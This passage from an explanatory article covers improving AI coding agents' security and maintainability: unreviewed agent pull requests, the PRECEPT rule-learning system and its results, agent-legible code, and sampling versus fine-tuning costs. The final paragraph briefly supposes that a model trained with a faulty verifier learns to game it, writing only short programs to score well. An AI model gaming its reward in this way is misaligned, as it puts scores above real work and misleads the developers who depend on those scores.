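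Human review could catch more, but it is already in short supply. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 58.2% of agents' pull requests in popular GitHub repositories received no explicit review. It also cites GitHub's figures showing that the share of pull requests first drafted by an agent rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September.

Checks are easiest to justify for faults that someone can describe in advance, and a company needs them for those faults even if its agent has been trained well. They help less with design. If a reviewer rejects a patch because it copies the layout code, someone has spent time finding the fault and the agent has to try again. An agent that usually calls the shared function would have avoided both.

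### Can agents learn rules without a change to their weights?

An agent could also keep a written record of its mistakes. Guo and colleagues first tested whether agents do this unaided, using Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each of 14 sequences, an agent wrote working but insecure code, saw the failing security tests and tried to repair the code. Then, in a new session, it got another task prone to the same type of vulnerability.

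The agents repaired 85.7% of the vulnerabilities. In the later tasks, they introduced the same type of vulnerability again 26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first task. They could write secure code when shown the problem, but what they learned did not carry over to later sessions.

Written guidance helped to the extent that it was specific:

| Guidance for the later task | Same vulnerability in working code |
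|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from a published guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant published principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for this particular task | 6.9% |

The published principles directly addressed most of these vulnerabilities, but supplying them had no measurable effect. For the invoice download, a general principle might be "validate all input". A version rewritten for that class of code might be "when a file name comes from a request, work out the full path and check that it is inside the allowed folder".

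Guo and colleagues' system, PRECEPT, produces rules at this intermediate level automatically. It starts with published principles, arranged in documents that the agent can open, and repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks that have both functional and security tests.
2. A separate copy of the model works out why each failure happened. A rule may be missing, the agent may not have opened it, its check may be too weak, or it may be so strict that the code rejects valid input.
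3. The model drafts a change to the rules that applies to a class of code and doesn't mention the training task.
4. The agent tries the tasks again with the old and new rules. The change stays only if the new attempts suggest that it helps without breaking too much working code.

One rule concerned redirects, which send a visitor's browser to another address. The original version was a general statement, and the agent's code redirected visitors to any address. A later version added a check, but the check let through `//evil.com`, which a browser treats as another site. The system classified the failure as a weak check and revised the rule again.

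On new tasks of the same kind, between 97.1% and 98.5% of the agents' working code was secure, compared with between 79.7% and 81.9% before. The share of all attempts that produced working, secure code rose by 8.9 to 11.6 percentage points, to about half, and the agents wrote working code at least as often as before. In the sequences with a repaired vulnerability, recurrence fell to 11.5%. The rules also worked for other agents and for a different model, Mistral Medium 3.5.

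Each of those tasks involves a single Python function. On 48 SusVibes tasks from real repositories, Codex wrote working and secure code on 6.9% of attempts, both without rules and with rules learned from the repositories. Avoiding about half of the 30 failures that Guo and colleagues examined would have required knowing how the project enforces security, which no general rule supplies. The agents also took a median of 108 steps in these repositories, compared with 9 on the short tasks, and rarely went back to the rules after they began editing.

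Learning the rules also took a lot of computation, with each run requiring between 35,600 and 46,400 attempts by the agent. An agent given the rules then read roughly twice as much text per task as one without them. By Kadam's standard, the fair comparison would be with the better of two attempts without the rules, but Guo and colleagues compared them only with other forms of written guidance.

Written rules have an advantage over training because people can read and correct them. One learned rule for Codex was to fill in templates with a Python function. That function treats double braces differently from the web templates in some tasks, so the code stopped working. A developer could find and delete that rule, but removing a single unwanted behavior from a model's weights is harder.

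PRECEPT still needs a verifier, though. It learned about security because its training tasks came with security tests. To learn rules for maintainability the same way, it would need follow-up changes or expert reviews, the same signals that a training reward lacks.

### Does readability matter if agents maintain the code?

All of this assumes that maintainable code is valuable, but that could change if people stop reading code. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, led an experiment that comes close to this. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team spent five months building a product in which the agent Codex wrote every line, including the tests. The product has daily users inside the company, and the team estimates that building it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

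According to *Agent-Legible Software*, a set of notes on the experiment, Lopopolo holds that code should be written so that an agent can navigate and change it, and not primarily for a human reviewer. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment gives this position some support, since Claude Code did about as well in messy repositories as in clean ones and read only about 7% fewer tokens in the clean ones.

But the practices listed in the notes are maintainability and robustness requirements. Files should have at most 350 lines, and an automatic rule rejects any network request that lacks a timeout or a retry plan. Many of the requirements have stayed the same even though the intended reader has changed. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, expects developers' tastes to matter less, but also says of programming frameworks that "what's good for humans is good for AI". *Optimize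 For Agent Legibility* advises developers not to give up human maintainability for an agent's convenience, because the best changes, such as clearer boundaries between parts of a program, help both humans and agents.

Structure affects agents too. In SWE-Maintain, an agent's narrow edits to the scheduling library caused later code to fail. The argument is therefore most convincing for properties that only help a person read, such as the wording of comments or a preferred layout. People will still need to understand some code, for instance when an agent can't repair a failure or somebody has to judge whether a security rule is right. This is a reason for training to measure maintainability by how well a later change goes and to give less weight to style. A five-month-old product can't show how such code will hold up after years of changes.

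### What training could add, and what it costs

Sampling can only select from what a model already produces, so it works best when good programs are fairly common. In Yao and colleagues' study, the largest model wrote correct and secure database queries 58.8% of the time before training. If four attempts were independent and a perfect checker chose between them, the chosen query would be correct and secure 97% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a single attempt by the trained model.

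On the other security tasks, only 11.0% of the untrained model's programs were correct and secure. If attempts were independent, four would include a correct and secure program about 37% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a single attempt by the trained model. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same way, and no checker is perfect, so sampling would do worse than both calculations suggest. For example, if an agent pastes in the layout code on every attempt, a ranker has no patch without it to choose.

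Training also replaces an added cost on every task with a single upfront cost. Suppose fine-tuning costs $600 and one attempt at a task costs $0.20. Best-of-four sampling adds $0.60 to every task, so a trained model that did equally well in one attempt would pay for itself after 1,000 tasks. In Kadam's comparison, trained models did not match best-of-four sampling in one attempt. They could still be worthwhile for companies whose agents work on long tasks, where three more attempts would be expensive.

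A trained habit might also last through a long attempt better than a rule the agent read a hundred steps earlier. No experiment here has tested this, but written rules failed most clearly in long attempts.

The fine-tuning for Kadam's study cost $5,900 and took 1,420 GPU hours, using models much smaller than today's leading agents and mostly short programs. Developers would have to repeat the work for each new model, whereas they can reuse analyzers, tests and PRECEPT's rules. A faulty verifier can also do more harm when it is used for training. A ranker that overvalues short programs can do limited damage when it chooses among four candidates, but a model trained to score well with it can learn to write only short programs.
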